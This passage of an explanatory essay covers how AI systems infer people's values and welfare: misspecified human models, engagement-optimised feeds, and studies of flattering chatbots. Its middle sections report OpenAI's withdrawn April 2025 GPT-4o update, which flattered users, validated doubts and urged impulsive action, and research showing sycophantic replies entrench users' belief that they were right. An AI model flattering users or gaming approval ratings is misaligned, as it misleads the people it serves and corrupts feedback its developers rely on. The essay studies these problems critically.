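This cut-off depends on the model being right about those chances. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows that the best cut-off for a correct prediction model can be a poor one for an incorrect model. An agency that switched to another model would therefore have to recalculate its cut-off, using a sample of people who had reported how they felt.

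### One model advising many people

If a thousand doctors each misjudge their patients in their own way, many of the errors offset each other across the population. When one model advises everyone, its errors may all point in the same direction. Suppose that the model makes a prediction for each of *n* people, that each error has a variance of *s*², and that any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The average error then has a variance of

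*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The second term shrinks as the number of people grows, but the first does not. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error when *s* is 10.

| People advised | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Even if the errors for different patients have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging a million predictions leaves almost a third of the original error. The correlation doesn't make the advice worse for a typical person, because each person's error still has a standard deviation of 10. But it means a model that underrates life on dialysis will give the same bad advice to patients everywhere, and a health service that uses the model's predictions to plan its budget can't count on the errors to cancel out.

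If everyone uses the same model, its errors are harder to notice because there is no other advice to compare it with. But once someone finds an error, the developer can correct it for everyone at once, which is much easier than retraining a thousand doctors.

Consulting several language models has limited benefit because they tend to agree with each other. The formula also applies to an average of *n* models' predictions for one person. If five models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging their predictions would reduce the typical error by only 18%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent.

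### When the human model is slightly wrong

An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour can also go wrong because its human model is inaccurate. A human model is a set of assumptions about how people's feelings or values produce what they say and do. When it doesn't match how people really behave, researchers call the mismatch "misspecification". No one can infer values from choices without such assumptions, and no assumptions about people are exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small mismatch does.

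*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in an AI's model of their behavior can lead to an arbitrarily wrong inference about what they value. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inference grows at most linearly with the error in the model.

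In a simplified version of their example, a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and the AI infers which end she prefers. She behaves almost exactly as the AI expects. But if she prefers settings near 0, she also hugely overvalues a range of settings around 1 that is so narrow it barely affects her overall behaviour. If the AI sees her choose a setting in that range, it will conclude that she prefers 1, which is nearly the opposite of the truth.

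Hong and colleagues think that this is unlikely in practice, because her odd behaviour has to occur at exactly the settings the AI observes. Their optimistic result rules out such cases. Let *θ* be the numbers that describe what a person values and *θ̂* the AI's estimate of them. Let *D* be the average mismatch between the person's real behaviour and the AI's human model, measured by how differently they assign probabilities to actions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then the expected squared error satisfies

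E‖*θ̂* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the assumed values move away from the best-fitting ones. The bound applies to the squared error, so researchers would have to cut the mismatch to a quarter of its size to halve the guaranteed limit on the error itself.

The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In their task, going up was the best move when the reward was low or high, but not when it was in between.

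The researchers then studied the error in small simulated worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The AI had to infer where the pad was from how someone flew. For one test, the researchers collected flights from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers made the AI's model of the player more like these people, the AI's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. However, the AI had to infer only one number, and the researchers could check its estimate because they had placed the pad. Nobody could check an AI's estimate of what a person wants from her career in the same way.

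Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They measure error in a way that gives zero only when two sets of values rank all plans in the same way. They object to using the distance between the two sets, since doubling all of a person's values can make that distance large without changing how she ranks any two plans. Reversing the sign of very small values reverses her ranking, even though the distance is tiny.

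By this measure, they prove that the standard human models can't guarantee a roughly correct inference if the AI is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future. This is because some pleasures and pains cancel out. Suppose that next year's feelings count 90% as much to her as this year's. A pleasure of 90 this year and a pain of 100 next year then add up to zero, so the pair doesn't affect her choices. An AI that also used 90% could wrongly attribute any number of such pairs to her and still rank her options correctly. But if it used 91%, each pair would add up to −1, and a pair a thousand times as large would add up to −1,000. An AI with the wrong discount rate can therefore infer values that explain her behaviour perfectly but rank her options very badly.

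A similar result holds for an AI that is slightly wrong about how her actions lead to outcomes. But being wrong about how randomly she chooses, the parameter *β* in the Boltzmann model, doesn't change the ranking, because it only rescales the AI's estimate of her values.

Both sets of results can be true, because Skalse and Abate describe what could happen in the worst case, while Hong and colleagues describe what happens under helpful conditions. One of those conditions is that a single set of values fits the behaviour best, and Skalse and Abate point out that this fails in most real cases. They also note that limiting which values the AI considers possible might avoid some of the worst cases. A person's momentary reports could provide such a limit, because they would show whether she felt the large pleasures and displeasures that the AI had attributed to her.

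*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which kinds of mismatch several common human models tolerate, and concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate mismatch outside very narrow domains. More encouragingly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that if values slightly different from a person's own would explain her behaviour, the values that the AI learns work about as well in new situations as her own behaviour would. That assumption suits someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal, but not the commuter who takes the train because she wrongly believes that the motorway is always jammed, since explaining her choices by her values alone might require very different values.

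### Which wrong assumptions do the most damage

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and a version of duration neglect. An AI estimated what these people valued from their behaviour. When it treated a systematic bias as random error, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because she hasn't considered a larger one further away. The AI then concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much.

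In many cases, the AI inferred a person's preferences much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. Biased behaviour could even reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not they liked speed, so the AI learned almost nothing about their preferences. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed drove off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. All of these people were simulated and had one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

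An AI can also make worse decisions for people when it misjudges their attitudes to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated users who, like many real people, don't simply weigh each outcome by its probability. An AI that assumed they did kept making worse decisions for them even as it saw more of their choices, probably because it distorted its estimate of their values to account for their attitude to risk. An AI that allowed for such attitudes did better. But when the simulated users did weigh outcomes by their probabilities, this more flexible AI needed more data to learn the same thing, so adding every known bias to a human model can slow learning.

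An AI can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one. An AI that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

In their simulations, Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse the AI's decisions were than if it had known the person's real options. Some mistakes about those options made no difference on average. The worst results came when the AI wrongly believed the person had a better option and also overlooked worse ones she had rejected. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the AI made only the first mistake. The typical loss was zero in both cases, so a few very large losses accounted for most of the difference.

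Those disasters happened because the AI inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman takes a night shift because her only alternative is unemployment. If the AI thinks she could have taken any of several day jobs, it will conclude that she likes working at night and may look for more night work for her. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had a wide range of options, so the AI is less likely to leave out the ones they rejected.

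An AI may also have difficulty learning the preferences of people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that watching someone learn may reveal which option she ends up preferring but show little about how she ranks the others unless the AI makes stronger assumptions about how she learns. For example, if she moves to a new city and settles on one café, an AI may know to recommend that café but not know which other she would like if it closed.

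### Correcting the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse is to treat high predictions with suspicion. In the simplest version, often called shrinkage, the AI moves each prediction towards the average for similar options:

corrected prediction = *m* + *w* × (prediction − *m*), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

*m* is the average true value of such options, *τ* is the standard deviation of those values, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the prediction errors. In the example of the ten unfamiliar cities, suppose the AI knows that such cities average 55 for people like this woman, with a standard deviation of 5. Its errors have a standard deviation of 10, so *w* is 25/125, or 0.2. A predicted 70 then becomes 58, which makes her own city, at 60, the better choice.

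If all the options had the same *m* and *w*, shrinkage would lower the AI's expectations without changing how it ranks the options. Shrinkage changes the choice when the AI knows more about some options than others. An AI rarely knows *m* and *τ* beforehand, but it can estimate them by pooling its predictions for many similar options. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that its author and his co-authors used this hierarchical approach in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

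Shrinkage can't remove an error that affects all the options. If the model overrates every city by 10 points and the AI estimates *m* from those predictions, the AI will shrink them towards an average also 10 points too high. Shrinkage also works against people with unusual tastes, because it treats a prediction that they would love an unpopular city as a probable mistake.

Predictions that already match people's average ratings at every level don't need shrinking, and shrinking them again would understate the differences between options.

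### Keeping more than one human model

An AI that isn't sure how to interpret the evidence can consider several human models and give each a probability. In the treatment example, people living with the impairment rated their lives at 70. Suppose the AI thinks that they might have come to use the scale differently, in which case the comparable figure for *q* would be 45. If *p* is the probability that the 70 is right, the expected value of *q* is

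45 + 25*p*.

Treatment A is worth 70 with probability *p* and 45 otherwise, so it is better on average than Treatment B, which is worth 56, when *p* is above 0.44. The AI can therefore choose by judging whether *p* is above that threshold, without settling how patients use the scale. A more cautious AI might guard against the worst case and choose B unless it was certain that the 70 was right, because A could be worth only 45. An AI that was this cautious in every decision would favour the options it already knew most about.

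This approach works only if one of the AI's models of humans is close to the truth. The AI also can't distinguish between models that predict the same behaviour by observing more behaviour, so the relative probabilities it initially gave those models won't change. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to values from examples in which both are known. Applying this to feelings would require records of people's choices and reports of how the outcomes felt.

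Another possibility is to give less weight to evidence that looks biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RLHF, in which a language model learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The test used questions designed to trigger common reasoning errors, and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A second language model judged how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and the training gave less weight to the more suspect ones.

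The resulting model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training that weighted all preferences equally. Changing the weight of all preferences together didn't help, because the wrong ones still outnumbered the right ones three to one.

The method depended on how well the judge detected bias. For 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with equal weights. For four kinds that it detected less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. The researchers checked and adjusted the judge using the questions' known answers, which don't exist for reports about feelings. If a judge of those reports reflected healthy people's belief that life on dialysis is miserable, it might classify the patients' good ratings as biased and give more weight to the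 inaccurate forecasts.

### Asking

Asking is most useful when the answer could change the decision. Suppose *p* is 0.5 in the treatment example. Without asking, the AI should choose A, which is worth 575 points on average. If it could learn the true value of *q*, it would choose A when *q* was 70 and B when *q* was 45, for an average of (700 + 560)/2 = 630. The answer is therefore worth up to 55 points, or about eight months of life at a quality of 80. It would be worth nothing if *p* were 1, because the AI would already be certain of *q*.

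The AI also has to know what to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied people teaching a robot by demonstration. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may carefully keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot works out which aspects of the task the person taught poorly, asks her to choose between two movements that differ in those aspects, and tells her what to pay attention to.

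In simulations, targeting the questions in this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, both the targeting and the explanations helped. Similarly, if a user had said a lot about the salary she wanted but nothing about living far from her friends, an AI adviser could ask her about the distance. But Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of things that might matter, so an AI using their method wouldn't ask about loneliness unless it was on the list.

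People can't always give a clear answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who has to choose between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers. She may have strong reasons on both sides and no settled way to weigh them. If a system forces her to choose, her answer may be arbitrary, but the system will treat it as a preference. In simulations, forcing people to choose made some measures of learning much worse and others only slightly worse. Letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions the system needed to ask.

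Asking people also can't reveal what they don't know. The patient choosing between treatments could give the AI only her forecast of 50, however carefully it worded the question. To find out whether patients use the scale differently, the AI would have to ask people who have the impairment ranking or calibration questions.

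## What deployed systems show about optimising engagement and approval

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots rarely find out how things turned out for a user weeks later. They mostly train their systems on what users do or say at the time. A company that chooses such a signal also adopts a model of human behaviour, because the signal measures benefit only if people behave as that model assumes.

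| Training signal | When the company gets it | When it measures benefit well |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, replies and viewing time | During use | People spend time only on what is good for them |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Just after a reply | People can tell at once whether a reply will help them |
| Surveys about which posts people want | Just after reading | People know what they are better off reading |
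| Reports of well-being | Weeks or months later | The company can separate its system's effect from everything else in people's lives |

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying to it or staying on it for two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A company can rank posts by predicted engagement without any theory of what is good for people, but the feed will look as if the company believed engagement measures benefit.

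### When longer visits mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host whose guests have emptied a bowl of crisps. The guests may want more, or they may hope someone takes the bowl away. If they had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could safely refill it.

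In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user wants. Three things determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, while the user still wants more. Each item also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
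- *p* is the chance that an item tempts her impulsive self to go straight on to the next one.

On average, she sees 1/(1 − *q*) items while she still wants more, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) because she can't stop. Her expected number of items *T* and her expected benefit *S* are therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

She knows herself well enough to stay away if *S* would be negative. The table gives some invented cases with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

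| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When a user views 10 items in a visit instead of 5, her benefit doubles if the content holds her interest longer, but halves if the content is only more tempting. The platform records 10 items in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only how tempting its content is, the content that maximises engagement leaves her with no benefit. Making it any more tempting causes her to quit, which could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

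Tempting content may also be better, so temptation isn't always bad for her. If *v* were 3 + *p* in this example, her benefit would rise until *p* reached about 0.55 and then fall. A platform can also misread engagement when nobody is acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest for an hour when one short video would have answered their question.

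Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. If *q* is larger than *p*, people should report more benefit from longer visits, at least beyond a certain length, and if *p* is larger, they should report less. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but could use the answers to decide how far to trust the clicks.

In this theoretical model, users correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them on average, so they never keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off. In the model, return visits are therefore better evidence of benefit than long visits. Real people predict less accurately, and someone who misjudges how a visit will leave her feeling could return every day and still be worse off.

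### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each person rated both sets in random order, without first seeing them in the feed. The researchers asked about each tweet right after the person read it and did not follow up with anyone later.

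The tweets chosen by the algorithm made people feel more of all four emotions in the survey than those in the chronological feed. Anger was higher by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.37. The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, because companies tend to keep algorithms that bring users back. Instead, the algorithm seems to have selected tweets that provoke strong feelings of any kind, which would make sense if both delighted and furious people reply.

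People also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted in general and a misleading one for politics, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

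The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed made people happier than the algorithm's feed did, and less angry, sad and anxious. Some of that improvement may come from people giving consistent answers, since someone who has just said a tweet made her angry may be reluctant to say she wants more like it. The feed also contained less hostility between political groups, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so a feed that people find more pleasant may also be more one-sided.

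These were reactions to single tweets, and they may not add up to a lasting change. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. But their comparison could understate the algorithm's influence. If people learn that angry tweets spread further, they may write more of them, and those tweets will then appear in the chronological feed too.

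### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they approve of a response. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

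During this kind of training, the model writes replies, the company scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

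OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go by the users' reaction. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

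OpenAI couldn't easily have caught this problem in the trial with users, because it judged the trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on those measures. The standard evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI later said they weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery. The warning came from the expert testers' impressions.

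The episode is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. It has since added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but some may still be satisfied with it after a year.

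### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

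The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The table compares the people who received flattery with those who didn't.

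| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these results, so telling people they are talking to an AI may not protect them.

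People also preferred the flattering replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that covers two of the experiments, reports that people rated these replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. A company that trained on either measure would push its model towards flattery. Return visits would mislead the company too, although they are a good sign of benefit in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. People could hardly take the flattery into account when deciding whether to come back, because they were equally likely to describe the flattering and unflattering chatbots as objective.

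The live experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The flattering chatbot was realistic, though, since it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

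The researchers measured everything straight after the reply or conversation, so "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated intention to return. They did not check whether people apologised less or how the relationships turned out. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The evidence that flattery misled people is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

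### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain and randomly assigned most of them to spend 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. A comparison group talked to the same model about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

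By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. They followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. But their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, and discussing a problem had temporarily lowered it.

This result doesn't show that the advice was useless. The comparison group also had a friendly conversation with an AI, and 59.5% of them said they had followed advice from it, so the study can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. One 20-minute talk may also be too little to change people's general well-being, even if it helped them to see a doctor or ask for a raise. The researchers had also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of bad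 advice.

The result does show why a company shouldn't treat compliance as evidence of benefit. A company that trained a model on whether people followed the model's advice would have counted these conversations as a success. Training on how people felt during the temporary dip might have taught the model to change the subject to hobbies. The follow-up gave no reason to prefer either kind of conversation.

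Advice may work better when the model has more information about the person. People were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had access to their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and they also reported higher well-being at the follow-up. However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes another long-running trial in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

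### What a company can learn from its own users

Companies have far more data than any of these researchers, but most of it comes from people who chose how much to use the product. Suppose heavy users of a chatbot rate their lives at 6 out of 10 and light users at 7. The chatbot may be making people unhappy, or unhappy people may be turning to it for company. Following the same people over time rules out stable differences between them as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out events in their lives. A woman whose partner has just left may start talking to a chatbot and become unhappier in the same week.

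Without a comparison group, a company can also misread changes over time. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships every day for five days with a chatbot that had a memory of earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their view of how useful and competent it was, changed mainly because of repeated use, whichever chatbot they had. A company that gave everyone a memory feature would probably have attributed the change in closeness to memory. Since everyone in the study used a chatbot, some of the change attributed to repeated use might come from answering the same questions every day.

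Average satisfaction can rise simply because dissatisfied people leave. If half of 100 users rate a product 4 and half rate it 8, the average is 6. If 20 of the unhappy users quit, the average among the remaining 80 rises to 6.5, although nobody is happier with the product. A company can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by continuing to survey people who have left.

Randomly assigning people to different versions keeps their own choice of version from biasing the results, as long as the company follows up everyone it assigned. Their reports of how they feel can still be misleading. A chatbot that keeps telling a user how well she is doing could make her feel better, or it could only change what she calls a good week, and her reports would look the same either way. People who know which version they have may also report what they expect to feel, which is a concern for the Facebook deactivation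 experiment too.

A company could give both groups the same calibration questions to see whether one group had started using the scale differently. It could also record outcomes that don't depend on a scale, such as whether someone has spoken to the sister she fell out with. For flattery, it would help to ask the sister too.

### Training on what happens later

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for the habit of training on immediate preferences and neglecting later consequences. It points out that social media companies have already tried to look further ahead by moving from clicks to "long-term value", but they usually measured that value by whether people kept using the platform. A person who can't stop using an app and one who is glad to have it would both count as successes.

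The opt-in mode proposed by Anderson and colleagues would use other outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They imagine a user who keeps asking an AI what to make of someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the AI reassures her that he is probably just busy. She likes the answer, and it may even be true, but after several weeks it has kept her from facing the situation honestly. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train a model to do better, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

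- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as feedback on the way.
- Ask people later how things turned out, and train the model to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity.

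Users could choose whether the AI carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule it. This is partly meant to answer the charge of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up questions raise privacy concerns and want the questions to be voluntary and few. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the model could learn what works for people who like answering surveys.

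Later reports are much easier to use for comparing two models than for training one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* at the usual level of significance, a company needs about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

reports for each model, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the reports. With a *σ* of 2.17, as for life satisfaction within income groups, it would need about 30,000 reports per model to detect a difference of 0.05 points. If one user in ten replied, it would have to ask 300,000 people about each model. That is feasible for a company like OpenAI, which said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

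Training is harder because the company has to know which replies to encourage. If a user received 200 replies before reporting on her month, her report doesn't show which of them helped, or whether any did, since she may also have changed jobs or recovered from flu. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and Anderson and colleagues note that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

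A second model that predicts outcomes would provide feedback on every reply, but it could introduce new errors. People who discuss a divorce will probably report lower well-being a month later than people who discuss holidays. A predictor that learned this pattern might give low scores to any reply that encouraged someone to talk about her divorce, even if talking helped. A chatbot trained to maximise predicted well-being would also tend to give replies whose benefits the predictor overrated, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. The company could reduce both problems by randomly varying some replies and regularly checking the predictions against new reports from users.

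Denton and colleagues conclude that developers have not yet systematically used the growing evidence on long-term effects to shape how models behave. Diaries and surveys that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and the results usually arrive after a company has finished training the model. For example, the trials by Luettgau and Akbulut and their colleagues measured how people changed over days or weeks but did not use the results to train a model.

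## Who should have the last word when the accounts disagree

An AI would learn more about how decisions turn out from users' later reports, but those reports wouldn't settle who should make the decisions. That is a moral question, and forecast tests can answer only the factual question of who predicts an experience best. A surgeon may know better than her patient how he will feel after an operation, but she still needs his consent.

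In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two arguments for leaving people free to run their own lives. The first is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. The second is that a person's own good doesn't give others the right to coerce her. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, weakens the first argument, at least for feelings people haven't had yet, but not the second.

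In the treatment example, treatment A is better than treatment B if quality of life with the impairment is above 56 out of 100. The patient expects it to be 50, the public expects 45, and people living with the impairment report 70. The table shows what an AI would do under five views about who should have the last word.

| Who has the last word | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| The patient, as she judges now | Chooses B |
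| The patient, as she would judge on reflection | Works out what she would choose if she knew about the 70 and had time to think |
| People living with the impairment | Chooses A |
| The public | Chooses B |
| The most accurate predictor | Chooses whichever treatment the best-tested forecast of her feelings favours |

### The person's judgement, now and on reflection

The patient has a strong claim to decide because she will live with the result. She also knows what she cares about besides feeling well, such as seeing a grandchild grow up. And if she has the last word, a faulty AI can do less damage. An AI that overruled people whenever it was confident would sometimes be confident and wrong. It might never discover the mistake, because people can report only on the option they got.

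Her choice of B may still rest on a bad forecast. Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would let him. By the same reasoning, the AI should tell the patient about the 70 and then let her choose.

Some philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. In AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies a similar idea to humanity. This approach corrects for people's bad forecasts, but nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want, so the AI has to predict that too.

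Suppose a woman's present choice between two options matches her reflective judgement 85% of the time. An AI predicts that judgement correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. They will disagree in 29% of cases, made up of 17% where she is right (0.85 × 0.20) and 12% where the AI is right (0.15 × 0.80). An AI that overruled her would usually be wrong by her own standards, even though it is right 80% of the time overall. At 90% accuracy, it would be right in 61% of the disagreements, but no one knows the true figure for her or for the AI.

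There may also be more than one reflective judgement to predict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, and that they partly form these preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. The patient might settle on A if she first met someone thriving with the impairment, and on B if she first met someone struggling with it.

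If the person can reflect on the disagreement, the simplest solution is to let her. The AI can give her both kinds of account, wait a few days and ask again. This takes longer than predicting her answer, but she makes the decision herself.

### Contentment and lowered expectations

People who live with an impairment know what it is like, but their contentment may partly reflect how little they have learned to expect. Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has unknowingly adjusted it to what she can get. One sign is that the preference reverses when the option comes within reach, whereas a preference learned from experience is more likely to last.

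Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what seems impossible. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen also pointed out that people in the Indian state of Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar but report far more illness.

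These examples support two separate objections. The first is that the reports are inaccurate, as they probably are when people who die younger say they are healthier. The second is that a report can be accurate about someone's feelings and still be a poor measure of how well her life is going. Measuring feelings more accurately wouldn't answer the second objection. If a woman who was never allowed to go to school is truly content, an AI that values only experience will find little reason to help her.

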